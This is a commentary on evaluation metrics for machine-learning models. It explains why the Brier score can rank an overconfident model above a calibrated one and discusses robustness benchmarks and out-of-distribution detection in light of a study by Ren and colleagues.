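The first term of the Brier score is the squared calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is always 99% confident and right 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.008 + 0.09, or about 0.098. A second model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.24. Lower is better, so the overconfident model gets the better score. The Brier score is therefore reasonable for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, but misleading for ranking different models. To rank models, Ren and colleagues recommend the root mean square calibration error, which was on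 average 11.5% higher for chat models than for their base models.

For robustness, the study implies that ImageNet-A scores no longer distinguish robust classifiers from accurate ones, at least among the 63 adversarially trained networks it covers, though attacks that adapt to the model still do. Hendrycks and Dietterich had tried to prevent this confusion in 2019 with the relative version of ImageNet-C's score, which subtracts a network's errors on clean images. Ren and colleagues complain that later researchers drifted away from such measures, and cite the paper that introduced CLIP as an example. That is a little unfair, since the CLIP paper also reported effective robustness, which corrects for accuracy on ordinary images.

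Ren and colleagues left anomaly detection out of their study, along with other areas that lack "well-established preexisting benchmarks", eight years after Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the standard test. They mention OOD detection as a field where researchers usually hold the model constant and compare only scoring methods, so differences in model capability don't affect the comparison. They expect researchers to abandon such customs once a benchmark becomes popular enough. Something similar had already happened in 2021, when Fort and colleagues replaced the network and improved results more than years of new scoring methods had.

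The experiments on ImageNet networks give a rough idea of what the missing figure might be. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation between accuracy and detection that would count as low, but their networks shared one design and one training set. Among the more varied networks of Li and colleagues, the pretraining data made a clear difference. Detection would therefore hardly track capability when only the training recipe changes, but it might when the amount and variety of the data change too.
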